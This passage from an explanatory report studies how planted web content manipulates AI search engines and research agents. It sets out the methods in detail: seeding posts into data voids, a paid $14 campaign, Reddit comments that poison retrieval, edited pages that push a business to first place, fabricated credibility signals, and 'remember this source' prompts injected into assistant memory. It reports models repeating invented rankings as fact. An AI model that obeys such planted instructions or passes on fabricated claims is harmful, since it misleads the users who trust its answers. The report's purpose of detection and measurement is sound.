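After publication, the researchers calculated two rates. The cite rate is the share of answers that link to at least one of their posts. The marker appearance rate is the share whose text contains at least one marker, with or without a link. Software searched for the exact phrases and numbers, and two of the researchers reviewed possible paraphrases, counting unresolved cases as no appearance. An answer with a link but no marker cites the post but doesn't show that the system used its distinctive claims.

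A marker must be rare to show that an answer drew on a planted post. One marker for a topic about programmers' jobs was "junior developers", a phrase likely to appear in almost any answer on the subject, so the test had to rely on the topic's invented research firm and its figure of 91.3%. Two later topics, a theme park and a photography project, shared the figures 2,874 participants and 41,680 images, so neither number alone could show which post an answer had drawn on.

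### How often the posts appeared

For the main experiment, the researchers picked each system's highest-ranked source that they were able to publish on. Some systems shared a source, so this gave nine sites. On each site they posted one article about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, one arguing a position on whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and one about an invented split keyboard. They then asked the systems five questions a day about each topic for a week. Later they repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a bookstore and a television show.

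| Answers counted | Number | Linked to a planted post | Contained a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three topics, full week | 1,004 | 176 (17.5%) | 75 (7.5%) |
| Three topics, after first citation | 375 | 176 (46.9%) | 73 (19.5%) |
| Invented concept, after first citation | 205 | 129 (62.9%) | 66 (32.2%) |
| Opinion question, after first citation | 85 | 16 (18.8%) | 3 (3.5%) |
| Invented product, after first citation | 85 | 31 (36.5%) | 4 (4.7%) |
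| Ten more invented topics, full week | 2,100 | 680 (32.4%) | 604 (28.8%) |

The 17.5% and the 62.9% come from the same experiment. To get the higher figures, Liu and colleagues started counting on the day a system first cited one of their posts on a topic, and left out any system that never did. This removed 629 answers, all without a citation, so the number of answers fell from 1,004 to 375 while all 176 citations still counted. The rule also guarantees every remaining system at least one success. Tencent's assistant Yuanbao scored 100% on the invented concept from five answers, one day's worth.

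The rate after first citation estimates how often people will see a planted page once a system has picked it up. The full-week rate is the one to use for judging what a week of posting achieves. If the 1,004 answers were split equally among the three topics, the full-week citation rates were roughly 39% for the concept, 5% for the opinion question and 9% for the keyboard.

Many answers also cited planted posts without repeating a marker. Perplexity cited posts about the invented concept in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a marker, while Doubao cited them in 30 of 35 and repeated markers in 23. For the keyboard, 31 answers linked to a planted post, but only four contained a marker. An investigator who counted only links would overestimate how much the keyboard posts changed what the systems wrote.

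In the follow-up, nine of the ten topics produced a citation or marker. The tenth, an aroma storage box, produced neither, apparently because the systems misread its name. The overall cite rate was nearly double that of the main experiment, probably because every topic was invented and the researchers used the three sites that had worked best. DeepSeek cited nothing in either test.

The published 95% confidence interval for the follow-up, 30.4% to 34.4%, is too narrow. It was calculated as if the 2,100 answers were independent, but answers about the same topic tend to succeed or fail together, and topic rates ranged from 0% for the storage box to 58.1% for the photography project. An interval calculated from the ten topic rates is about 21% to 44%.

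### Data voids

The simplest explanation for the invented concept's success is that, like the Apollo-9, it filled a data void, so few or no other pages competed with it. The opinion posts had to outrank years of articles about programmers' jobs before a model would read them.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of gap. They published 56 pages, each with its own harmless fabricated claim, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about those claims. A page's content or link appeared in 31% of answers. The rate was 42.3% for the 41 pages that were either on an established site or on new sites the researchers had submitted to Google for indexing. If each page received the same number of questions, those 41 account for practically all the successes (0.423 × 41/56 = 0.31), and the other 15, on new sites that nobody had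 submitted, almost never appeared in answers. A seller's page therefore has to be indexed before it can exploit a data void.

A void can exist without an invented name. Guerra and colleagues used five kinds that Golebiewski and boyd had described in earlier work on search engines, including breaking news, terms that have fallen out of use, and unusual wording for a familiar idea. For example, "dual-proof login" means roughly the same as two-factor authentication, but searching for the odd phrase can lead to different pages. A seller who gives an ordinary sensor a grand trade name could benefit in the same way, because the seller will have written almost everything published under that name.

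The Fudan results show that an unused name does not guarantee citations. The split keyboard and the Cactus Gravity Protocol were both fictitious, but only three systems cited the keyboard, while eight cited the protocol. The keyboard questions were about whether it suited a given use, how it compared and whether to buy it, and the web is full of material on those subjects for real keyboards. Existing material that answers the question probably matters more than existing material that uses the name. That doesn't explain Qwen, which never cited the protocol but cited the keyboard in 20 of 35 answers. Liu and colleagues concede that they cannot isolate a cause, because the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

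An informal test by the BBC reporter Thomas Germain suggests that planting an answer gets harder once other pages cover the topic. In a 2026 Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes publishing an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. It cited a made-up contest in South Dakota and put Germain first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it as fact. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival ranking with herself on top, but a chatbot still named Germain. Germain thinks her attempt failed mainly because the BBC's own report and several blog posts had already repeated the original story.

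Neither reporter said how many times they asked, so the test gives no success rate. The BBC report said the ranking was false, but may have strengthened it by adding another page on a subject that had almost none. Naming an invented product in a published report changes what later searches will find, so investigators should finish testing before they publish.

### A better site or more posts

A seller can either look for sites that the systems already cite or publish more. Liu and colleagues compared sites using five pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure and length but made conflicting claims, so the claims in an answer would show which article the system had used. One article went on a site that the systems had cited often in March, and the other went on a site they had cited rarely or never. In all five pairs, the first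 citation or marker came from the article on the often-cited site.

The researchers then added posts on the weaker sites until a system cited one. The best of these sites needed 20 posts. In the worst case, 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site went a week without a citation. That result doesn't apply to all self-hosted sites, since Germain's single page on a personal website did much better. The hot-dog question had no competition, while the destinations were real places, and Google may have been crawling Germain's site for years.

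To test the effect of volume, the team published articles about six invented topics on Sohu, a Chinese portal. One topic got a single article, and the others got 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20. Citations rose from 24 for the single article to 128 for the 20. That is 5.3 times as many citations for 20 times as many articles, and it probably overstates the gain. Five questions on ten systems make only 50 answers per topic, so some answers must have linked to several of the 20 articles. The citation count could therefore rise without more people seeing the claim. Each volume also had its own topic and publication date, and either could account for part of the difference.

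### Delay and deletion

The 27 articles from the main experiment stayed online for 11 days while the researchers repeated their questions daily. Doubao cited the Cactus Gravity Protocol posts the day after publication. Citations from ChatGPT and Wenxin built up more slowly, on the third to fifth days. Testing only the day after a suspicious article appears can therefore miss a system that cites it later in the week.

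The team then deleted all the posts and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations to the opinion posts disappeared by the first day, but Doubao kept citing the deleted concept posts until the test ended, probably because it relied on a stored copy or an index that the provider had not yet refreshed. Taking down a planted page may not correct the answers straight away, and the provider may also have to remove the page from its index. Saving a copy of a cited page early is useful because the link may soon stop working while the claim continues to circulate.

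### A campaign for $14

To find out whether anyone sells this route, Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 GEO providers and bought one vendor's cheapest service. They posed as researchers seeking more visibility for a publication and supplied an invented imaging technique, with made-up abbreviations and measurements as markers. They had already checked that the technique did not appear in answers from the ten AI search systems or in results from three ordinary search engines.

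The vendor confirmed payment of $14 at 18:16 and by 18:44 had published 13 posts on five sites, four of which the systems often cited. At 19:44 Doubao cited one of the posts on Sohu, and its answer contained several of the markers. The vendor had used accounts with a history of posts about unrelated businesses, which is relevant to detecting coordinated accounts.

This is a complete chain of evidence from a payment to a chatbot's answer, which the Apollo-9 broadcast did not provide. But it comes from a single purchase on an invented subject with no competition, and the researchers verified a citation on only one system, so it doesn't show how often such campaigns work or whether $14 could buy a mention among real brands. The researchers deleted their own experimental posts, but could only ask the vendor and the sites to remove the purchased ones.

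### One page behind many questions

The Fudan team mostly wrote new articles. An attacker can instead add a sentence to a page that already ranks well, such as a popular forum thread. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this attack in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* and called it WARP, for Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the pretraining experiments.) They tested deep-research agents, which split a question into many searches and write a long report from what they find.

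An outsider can't predict those searches, which might seem to make such an agent hard to target. But searches on the same subject often return the same page. The researchers measure this by a page's recurrence, the share of a set of related questions for which the agent retrieves it. If the agent retrieves the page for *k* of *n* questions, then

$$\text{recurrence} = \frac{k}{n}$$

One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners, which gives a recurrence of 11/11, or 1.

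The researchers ran 176 questions in 11 topic groups through three open agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-generated content (UGC) made up 17–23% of the URLs the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. For each agent, in at least ten of the 11 groups, the same UGC page came up for two or more questions. Each group consisted of one to three starting questions and machine-written rephrasings of them, so the questions are more alike than those real people ask, and pages probably recur less often in ordinary use.

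The team also examined citations from two commercial agents. UGC made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, but only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748. Both products hide their retrieval, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's agent rarely finds UGC pages or reads them without citing them.

### Exposure times mention

To avoid putting spam on the live web, Zhang and colleagues placed a program between each open agent and its search service. When a search returned the target page, the program added promotional text for an invented company or product before the agent saw the result. If no search returned that page, the program left the results unchanged. This let the team record directly whether an agent had been exposed to the promotional text.

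In the main test they added about 13 words to the short preview that accompanies a search result. The target was the UGC page that each agent had retrieved most often for that topic. In these experiments, no agent mentioned the invented name without exposure to the text, so

$$\Pr[\text{mention}] = \Pr[\text{exposure}] \times \Pr[\text{mention} \mid \text{exposure}]$$

Co-STORM retrieved the altered page in 60.6% of runs and included the invented name in its report in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs.

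| Agent | Exposure, one page | Mention given exposure, one page | Mention in all runs, one page | Mention in all runs, three pages | Mention in all runs, three full threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 45.8% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 32.8% | 18.3% |

All three agents were more likely to retrieve the altered page than to name the product after retrieving it. A defence that made the model more careful about what it repeats could therefore matter as much as one that stopped it from retrieving the page. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exposure is the bottleneck, which is true for citation in Co-STORM, since it cited the altered page every time it retrieved it.

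The equation needs another term for a real brand, because an agent may name it without seeing the planted text:

$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E]\Pr[M \mid E] + \Pr[\text{not } E]\Pr[M \mid \text{not } E]$$

If an agent named the real maker of a health band in 20% of the runs in which it didn't retrieve a planted comment, then with Co-STORM's other figures it would name the maker in 0.307 + 0.394 × 0.2, or about 39%, of all runs. It would be wrong to credit the comment with the whole 39%, because the agent would have named the maker in many of those runs anyway.

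The 13-word result also depends on the new words appearing in the search preview. On the real web, the search engine chooses which part of a thread to show there, and it may never pick a recent comment. The test in the last column of the table didn't depend on the preview, because the researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 words of promotion at the end. Mentions fell for all three agents, by more than half for Co-STORM, but still appeared in 18–31% of reports, even though the promotion was under 4% of the text the agents retrieved.

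Results also varied by topic. When an agent saw the planted text, it mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company in 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. Each figure comes from a few dozen runs at most. Exposure was close to zero for questions about the best supplements for building muscle or losing weight, because few UGC pages appeared repeatedly.

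### Supplements with little published evidence

After a draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit supplement communities reported that promoters were already trying this. Zhang and colleagues then ran Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from real Reddit posts, mostly about substances that lack US regulatory approval and have little authoritative evidence behind them. They inserted a short user comment praising an invented compound into the search previews.

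The agent saw the comment in 99 runs (21.5%) and named the compound in 46 reports (10%). When it saw the comment, it named the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the earlier 50.6%. The overall rate fell from 30.7% to 10% almost entirely because the agent saw the comment less often, as expected with more varied questions. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to ordinary use, at least on this subject.

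The researchers describe these 46 reports as recommending the compound, but they counted any report that named it. In their published example, the report says that some users had switched to it and seen better results, which is favourable but weaker than advice to take it. Such a mention could still do harm, because a reader may go looking for a substance that no regulator has checked.

### Defences that did not work

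Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of defence on the agents. One was to block eight large UGC sites, which removes any text planted there but misses planted text on other sites. Blocking barely lowered Co-STORM's average quality score, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers argue that it still makes reports worse by discarding genuine experience, and that an automated score is a poor judge of what first-hand accounts add. That is plausible, but it means we don't know how much blocking harms the reports.

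They next tried to detect the planted text by its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a passage. Older attacks often used garbled strings, which have high perplexity. The planted recommendations had slightly lower perplexity than ordinary comments because they were more fluent, so a filter that removes surprising text would remove real users' comments first. The three detectors scored between 0.615 and 0.675, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also considered having a language model screen every retrieved passage. They estimated that screening only user-generated content would take 7–11% more model calls, but did not report how well it would work.

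The last defence compared finished reports. A poisoned report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on different questions in the same topic group resembled one another, and the researchers took this as evidence that output checks fail. The evidence is weak, because reports on different questions would be expected to differ more. Two clean runs of the same question would have been a fairer baseline. The check would also be hard to use, since an investigator with a suspicious report seldom has a clean copy for comparison.

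### Live posting and simulation

Live posting tests every step that a seller has to get through. The post must survive moderation, enter a search index and compete with other pages on the web, and a commercial product generates the answer. Only a live test could have revealed that Doubao cites deleted pages. But the Fudan team could not see what the systems retrieved. When DeepSeek cited nothing, they could not tell whether it had failed to retrieve the posts or had retrieved them but did not cite them.

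The Cornell Tech simulation makes that distinction, and it lets researchers run a question with and without the planted text. It also lets them test subjects such as unapproved drugs, where a live post might hurt someone. But the researchers had to assume that the text stays online and gets indexed, and they could use only open agents, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date. They also picked their targets from the agents' own search records, an advantage over a real seller, who would have to guess from public search results. However, they placed the text at the end of a thread, which may understate its effect, since a comment near the top would probably do better.

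These gaps matter most for Reddit, which supplied most of the user-generated content that the agents in the Cornell Tech study retrieved. The Fudan team rated Reddit among the harder sites for a new account to post on, and their main experiment covered nine other sites. Neither group showed that a comment on a live Reddit thread can get past moderators and into a commercial chatbot's answer.

Reddit told 404 Media in *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that it has been detecting manipulated content for 20 years. The same article reports that the subreddit r/biohackers banned discussion of peptides because promotion had become overwhelming. Its moderator described a post that asked for advice on cholesterol, collected replies, and only then included a link to an app the moderator believes the poster created. Moderators eventually removed the post, but a crawler could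 have copied the page first.

Companies that run commercial systems, such as Google and OpenAI, could fill the gap without posting anything. They could insert test text into pages after their systems retrieve them, as the Cornell Tech team did with open agents, and measure both exposure and mention in the products people use.

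## Recognising fabricated signs of credibility

Once a planted page reaches a model, its effect depends on what the model treats as evidence, so sellers add fabricated signals, or invented signs of credibility, such as a fake expert or a ranking nobody compiled. The table sorts the common ones into seven kinds. One campaign can use several, as the Apollo-9 articles did. The wording alone rarely shows whether a signal is genuine, so the last column lists what to check outside the page.

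| Fabricated signal | Why it looks natural | What to check outside the page |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of rank | Real buying guides rank products | Whether the named publisher issued the ranking, and how it chose and tested the products |
| Invented expert or institution | Health and technology articles often quote one | Professional registers, the institution's own website, the expert's earlier work |
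| False review | Real buyers also mention small details and minor faults | Purchase records, the reviewer's other posts, whether the product was on sale at the time |
| Precise but unsupported figure | Real tests report exact numbers | The original test report, including who ran it and on how many people or devices |
| Circular citation | Articles routinely cite one another | Where the chain of links ends, and whether anything there supports the claim |
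| Apparent agreement among sites | Many sites cover a popular product | Who owns the sites, who paid for the articles, whether they share a source |
| Text shaped like the answer to a buyer's question | Buying guides and question-and-answer pages have the same form | Who published it, and whether a real comparison lies behind the advice |

### Relevance, style and source

An early experiment suggested that signs of credibility had little effect on models' answers. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) describes how the researchers asked models contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and supplied two paragraphs from real websites that supported opposite answers. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. The researchers then had another model edit the paragraphs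 and measured the win rates again.

Wan and colleagues found that edits making a paragraph more relevant to the question raised its win rate substantially, even when the only change was an opening sentence saying which question it addressed. Adding scientific references or adopting a more objective tone made little difference or lowered the win rate. Quotations and statistics did help in the 2023 GEO experiment, but that experiment measured how much of an answer cited a page, while Wan and colleagues measured which side the answer took.

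The models in the 2024 test saw no web addresses, dates or headings, so they had little information about who had published a paragraph. Later tests supplied that information. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person or thing, first without sources and then with an invented source for each. They measured how far the sources changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, and a seller can misstate both figures.

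The form of a document also affects whether AI agents adopt its claims. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) presented misleading claims to research agents in six combinations of software and model. On average, the agents adopted the claim 61.0% of the time when it came from a high-authority source and 46.2% when it came from a low-authority one. The rate varied more by document type. It was 61.0% for texts resembling academic papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for posts.

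These findings don't quite contradict the 2024 result. A web paragraph with a few added references still looks like one, whereas the later test changed the apparent type of the whole document and used newer models.

### Experts, institutions and reviewers

*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models became less accurate when a highly credible persona endorsed a wrong answer, even if they reasoned step by step before answering. It also found a pattern in a model's internal activity that represented expertise. Subtracting this pattern removed the bias, and adding it made the model trust endorsements from less credible people.

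An academic title alone seems to have much less influence. Schuster and colleagues found that adding one to a person's name had only a weak effect, so an invented institution may help a seller more than an invented "Dr". In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced some of the search results with planted ones. A single result that posed as an institutional source, with made-up credentials and academic formatting, led the models to recommend the planted product or service in 14.2% of runs.

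Suppose an article quotes a hospital cardiologist praising the Tarn band. If the country's medical register lists every licensed doctor and has nobody of that name, the expert is almost certainly fake. A web search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because many real doctors have little presence online. Even if the doctor exists, the seller may have invented the quotation, so the investigator still has to ask the doctor or the hospital.

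Models give less weight to anonymous reviewers than to institutions, but a seller can invent many reviewers. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating information from less credible sources could reverse a model's preference for a more credible one. When a product with few real buyers suddenly gets many detailed reviews, it is worth comparing them with sales records.

### Agreement that leads back to one source

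Agreement counts as evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose a laboratory is three times as likely to praise a good health band as a bad one. If three laboratories test the Tarn band separately and all praise it, the odds that it is good rise by a factor of

$$3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$$

Three articles repeating one laboratory's verdict raise the odds by a factor of only 3. If the maker invented the verdict, the articles shouldn't raise the odds at all.

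Models often fail to make this distinction. In one of Chen and colleagues' attacks, three planted search results posed as different kinds of source, such as an institution, a news site and a forum, and each supported the same product. The models recommended it in 24.8% of runs. In another attack, a review cited a fake authority and a forum post cited both, and the recommendation rate rose to 37.2%. Both attacks replaced the top three of ten search results, so the number of planted pages doesn't explain the difference. The second attack should have been easier to discount, because its citations showed that all the support came from one source. However, two versions of Gemini were more susceptible to the separate endorsements.

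Chen and colleagues also found that success rose with the number of distinct sources but did not change when the same source appeared repeatedly. This is more reassuring than what Schuster and colleagues found about repetition. The models Schuster and colleagues tested mostly had to choose between two answers about something invented, with no other pages to consult, which may have given repetition more influence.

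The security company Lasso found that false corroboration had a large effect on whether some models promoted a false health claim. It built a recipe website stating that colloidal silver heals coeliac disease and, according to an interview with CloudTweaks (2026), tried 17 techniques and five combinations to promote the claim. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Llama 4 Maverick promoted the claim in 92% of runs when several fake editorial articles repeated it, and in 98% when the researchers added a listicle. With both, GPT-4o-mini promoted it in 84% of runs, but Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently resisted.

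An investigator can follow each article's citations as far back as they go and compare the articles' mistakes. If five articles give the same wrong battery capacity for the Tarn band, they almost certainly have a common source. That source could be a press release with an honest mistake, so the shared error shows that the articles aren't independent but doesn't show who arranged them.

### Answers written in advance

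Text written as an answer to a buyer's question differs from the other signals because it can be entirely true. It works by being relevant, which helps a page in search and also helped in Wan and colleagues' test. 404 Media describes a Reddit comment of a few sentences about an invented dating app for divorced men over 50. The comment used almost the same words as someone would use to ask for such an app. A model's answer to that question included a link to the thread and the claim that such men would find the app particularly beneficial.

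Honest sellers write question-and-answer pages for the same reason, so the format alone is poor evidence of manipulation. A search of the app stores would have shown that this app didn't exist. For a real product, the investigator has to find out whether the writer compared it with anything, and who the writer works for.

### SIREN: one edited page, all else fixed

Most of these tests add whole planted sources. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of editing a single page while keeping every other source the same. They asked two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for shortlists of restaurants, hotels, wildlife tours and vegan-pizza restaurants in named cities. Anthropic's tools searched the web and fetched the pages, which the researchers saved.

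For each question and target model, the researchers chose a real business to promote, usually one missing from the model's original list, and one saved page that mentioned it. An attacking model edited the page. The target model then answered again from the full set of saved pages, in the same order, and a judging model reported the business's rank to the attacking model. This continued until the business came first or 20 attempts had failed. Each attempt started from the original page.

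The researchers tested 23 techniques, some adding claims to a page and others adding instructions. The additions went in the visible text, in the hidden descriptions attached to links and images, or in the page's metadata, and some were encoded so that a human reader would not understand them. The researchers tried all 23 techniques with both models on two questions, for a total of 92 trials. They then ran another 32 trials on the other two questions, using eight techniques that had done well.

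The business reached first place in 62 of the 124 trials. It never did so in 160 answers based on the unedited pages, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Only 12 trials succeeded on the first attempt, which suggests that being able to retry helps an attacker a good deal.

The 50% success rate is slightly inflated because the second batch used techniques already known to work. The first batch's rate of 43% (40 of 92) is a better guide to the whole set. Trials on the same question also used the same pages, and success ranged from 26% to 100% across the eight combinations of question and model.

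Caville and colleagues replayed each of the 62 winning edits in ten fresh sessions. On average, the business came first in 80.5% of them, with a large difference between Haiku (93.6%) and Sonnet (58.3%). This reproduction rate covers only edits that had already worked once. If the failed edits would never have put the business first, an edit from a randomly chosen trial would do so in about

$$0.5 \times 0.805 \approx 0.40$$

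or 40% of fresh sessions.

One trial shows why precise figures work. Sonnet at first left a tour operator off its list and recommended three rivals, citing their review counts and ratings. Broad praise on the operator's own page got it only a mention outside the list. When the edits imitated the rivals' figures, with an invented review count and platform ranking, the operator rose to second place, and Sonnet wrote that it "markets itself as" top-rated. By the ninth attempt it was first, and Sonnet stated the invented ranking as fact. A number stated confidently and without a source is therefore not evidence that the system checked it. A reader could have checked this ranking by opening the operator's page on the review platform.

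SIREN cannot show whether a search would return the edited page, because the researchers started with pages that a search had already found and supplied them directly to the model. On the live web, an edit might lower a page's search ranking, or the system might strip out the part that contains the edit. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* suggests how much this can matter. In its controlled tests, about 80% of queries returned the attacker's answer, but the figure fell to nearly one in four among more than 100,000 clean documents.

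### Why plain claims beat instructions

Caville and colleagues compared claims with instructions placed in the same part of a page. They scored each trial by its normalised rank gain:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\rho_0 - \rho^*}{L - 1}$$

ρ<sub>0</sub> is the business's starting rank, ρ* is the best rank it reached and *L* is the length of the list. A business outside the list counts as rank *L* + 1, and the researchers capped the score at 1. Moving from outside a five-place list to second therefore scores (6 − 2)/4 = 1, the same as moving to first. Because of this, the table also gives the number of first places, counted from the results for each technique.

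| Where the edit went | First place with claims | First place with instructions | Mean gain, claims | Mean gain, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | 10 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0.958 | 0.208 |
| Link and image descriptions | 4 of 8 | 1 of 12 | 0.562 | 0.146 |
| Link and image descriptions, encoded | 2 of 4 | 2 of 8 | 0.500 | 0.375 |

The comparison is not perfectly even, because some instructions told the model to leave out a rival instead of promoting the chosen business. None of those instructions got the business to first place. Without them, visible instructions still succeeded in only two of eight trials.

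This is probably because a model answering from web pages needs to use the facts in them but has no reason to follow their instructions. Sonnet sometimes recognised an instruction, described it as embedded in the page and identified the source. It did not consistently do this for false claims, which look like the material it is supposed to use.

Chen and colleagues also found that false facts worked more often than instructions when both were hidden in the same places on the same pages. Across the 13 models, hidden instructions succeeded in two of 572 runs and hidden false facts in 14. Eight of those 14 came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the advantage is less general than the totals suggest. Both rates are far below the 14.2% for the visible fake institution.

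An investigator who searches only for hidden commands will therefore miss most of the planted content that works. A hidden command is still valuable evidence when found, because telling a chatbot to rank a company first is deliberate, whereas a false figure may be an honest mistake.

### Instructions in an assistant's memory

Instructions can also reach a chatbot through its user. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) examined links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens the user's chatbot with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks the chatbot to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source.

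Many assistants keep a memory of facts and preferences that they consult in later conversations. An assistant that saves the request may treat it as the user's own preference and favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten about the button. Unlike a command hidden in a retrieved page, this instruction arrives as though the user had typed it.

Over 60 days, Microsoft found about 50 different prompts of this kind in emailed links. They came from 31 real companies, including health and finance businesses and a security vendor. Some prompts contained instructions to save whole passages of marketing copy. Free tools for making the buttons were already available.

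These numbers show that ordinary companies are willing to use hidden instructions, but they count only attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how often the instructions changed a recommendation. It says that the effects varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

A poisoned memory affects one person's account, so an investigator who repeats the question from a fresh account will probably get a clean answer. The evidence is in the user's settings, where most assistants list what they have saved, and in the link that planted the memory, which contains the full prompt. Organisations can search their email and web records for links that open an assistant with a request to remember or trust a source. The investigator should copy a suspicious memory and ask the original question, then delete the memory and ask again.

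Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a doubtful recommendation and give references. The references may be useful, but the explanation deserves less trust, because when Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a paragraph was, the ratings had little relation to which paragraphs swayed the models' answers.

### A brand name in passing

A planted page can also promote a product without praising it. In *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, Kriplani and Wang (2026) used a group of cooperating models to rewrite one sentence in each of 1,000 informational articles. The new sentence mentioned one of 60 invented brands in passing, with no recommendation, link or claim of superiority. They made two versions of each article, one with a brand from the article's own field and one with a brand from a different field.

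The researchers then ran a RAG system over the collection with each of five models, asking questions that did not name the brand. GPT-5-mini had the highest rates, and the table shows its results for brands in the article's field.

| Type of question | Search returned the edited passage | Answer mentioned the brand | Answer recommended the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the original article | 82.2% | 62.7% | 45.3% |
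| About the wider field | 48.0% | 35.3% | 24.6% |

When the search returned the passage for a question based on the article, GPT-5-mini mentioned the brand 75.9% of the time. The questions about the wider field are closer to what a shopper would ask, since few people phrase a question around one particular article.

Even the lower rates probably overstate the effect a single sentence could have on the live web. The experiment assumed that the article was already in the system's collection, which held only 1,000 articles. Kriplani and Wang had also removed product roundups, comparison pages and articles with many brand names, so the invented brand faced much less competition than it would in a real search for health bands. They also counted any answer that presented the brand as something the user could consider as a recommendation.

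Eight people judged 25 of these paragraphs and 25 that a model had written from a single prompt. They called the first group promotional 31% of the time and the second 57%. Without unedited paragraphs for comparison, we can't tell how far 31% is above the rate for ordinary writing.

Fact-checking may find nothing wrong with a sentence that has had a brand name added to it. An archived copy of the article is more useful because it can show that the name was added later and the surrounding text did not change. The site may have added the name for an honest reason, so the investigator would still need evidence of payment or unauthorised editing.

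### Distortion spread across related questions

Planted content can also influence views on a question without addressing it directly. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on opinions instead of products. For example, to change what a system conveys about a possible AI bubble, an attacker could plant documents about Microsoft's shares, returns on investment and the dot-com crash. The system's answers on these topics might each seem reasonable but together favour one view.

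The researchers used 40 topics with 5,843 related questions, an average of 146 per topic, and planted ten documents for each topic. An automated agent grouped the questions by shared search results and logical connections, then wrote each document to influence the answers to as many questions as possible. Between 12% and 33% of answers moved toward the target opinion, depending on the search method, the model and the direction of the attack.

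Some of that movement is noise. In one test of an older attack, 4.5% of answers counted as having moved, although the planted documents appeared in the search results for only 0.8% of questions. The experiment also used two small open models modified to remove their refusals, so its rates may not carry over to commercial chatbots.

Gong and colleagues also ran a study with 81 students, using Joe Biden and LeBron James as topics. Among those who questioned the manipulated system, 51.85% moved toward the target view. Another group looked for manipulation in the answers, and only 22% identified the target for Biden and 7% for James. But about half of that group suspected the Biden answers of manipulating opinion about something else. No group looked for manipulation in clean answers, so it is unclear how many would have suspected those too.

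A seller could do the equivalent by publishing articles about heart health, ageing parents and sleep that all lead toward one kind of health band. No experiment covered here has tested this. If it works, an investigator who checks only the question "Which health band should I buy?" would miss much of the campaign. When Gong and colleagues told the system to stay neutral on the main topic, the attack kept about 60% of its reach, because many of the affected questions did not mention that topic. An investigator who finds one distorted answer should also test the questions a buyer might ask before choosing a product.

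## Measuring how easily a model endorses planted content

Agencies advertise how often chatbots recommend their clients after a campaign, and researchers report how often an attack succeeds. Neither figure alone shows how much the planted content changed the answers, because a model might have recommended the same product without it.

### Why a raw success rate misleads

Suppose a researcher plants a review of the Tarn band in the pages that two chatbots read, then asks each one 100 times to recommend a good health band. The researcher then repeats the test without the review.

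| Chatbot | Recommends Tarn with the review | Recommends Tarn without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 5 points |
| B | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 18 points |

Going by the raw success rate, A is easier to manipulate. But A already liked the Tarn band, and the review moved B more than three times as far. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the rate with the review, *p*<sub>0</sub> the rate without it and *n* the number of runs of each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

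$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is about 12 points for A and 8 for B, so the review may have had no effect on A. Reducing A's margin to 5 points would take about 600 runs of each version.

A high baseline also occurs in real experiments. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, made web pages for fictitious cameras and asked Bing Copilot to choose between these cameras and real ones. Copilot recommended a fictitious camera 34.0% of the time before the researchers hid instructions in its page and 59.4% of the time afterwards, so the instructions added about 25 percentage points. The baseline was high partly because the researchers had to name the fictitious cameras in the question and tell Copilot where to find them.

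A sound test also keeps the other pages and their order unchanged, and scores mention and endorsement separately.

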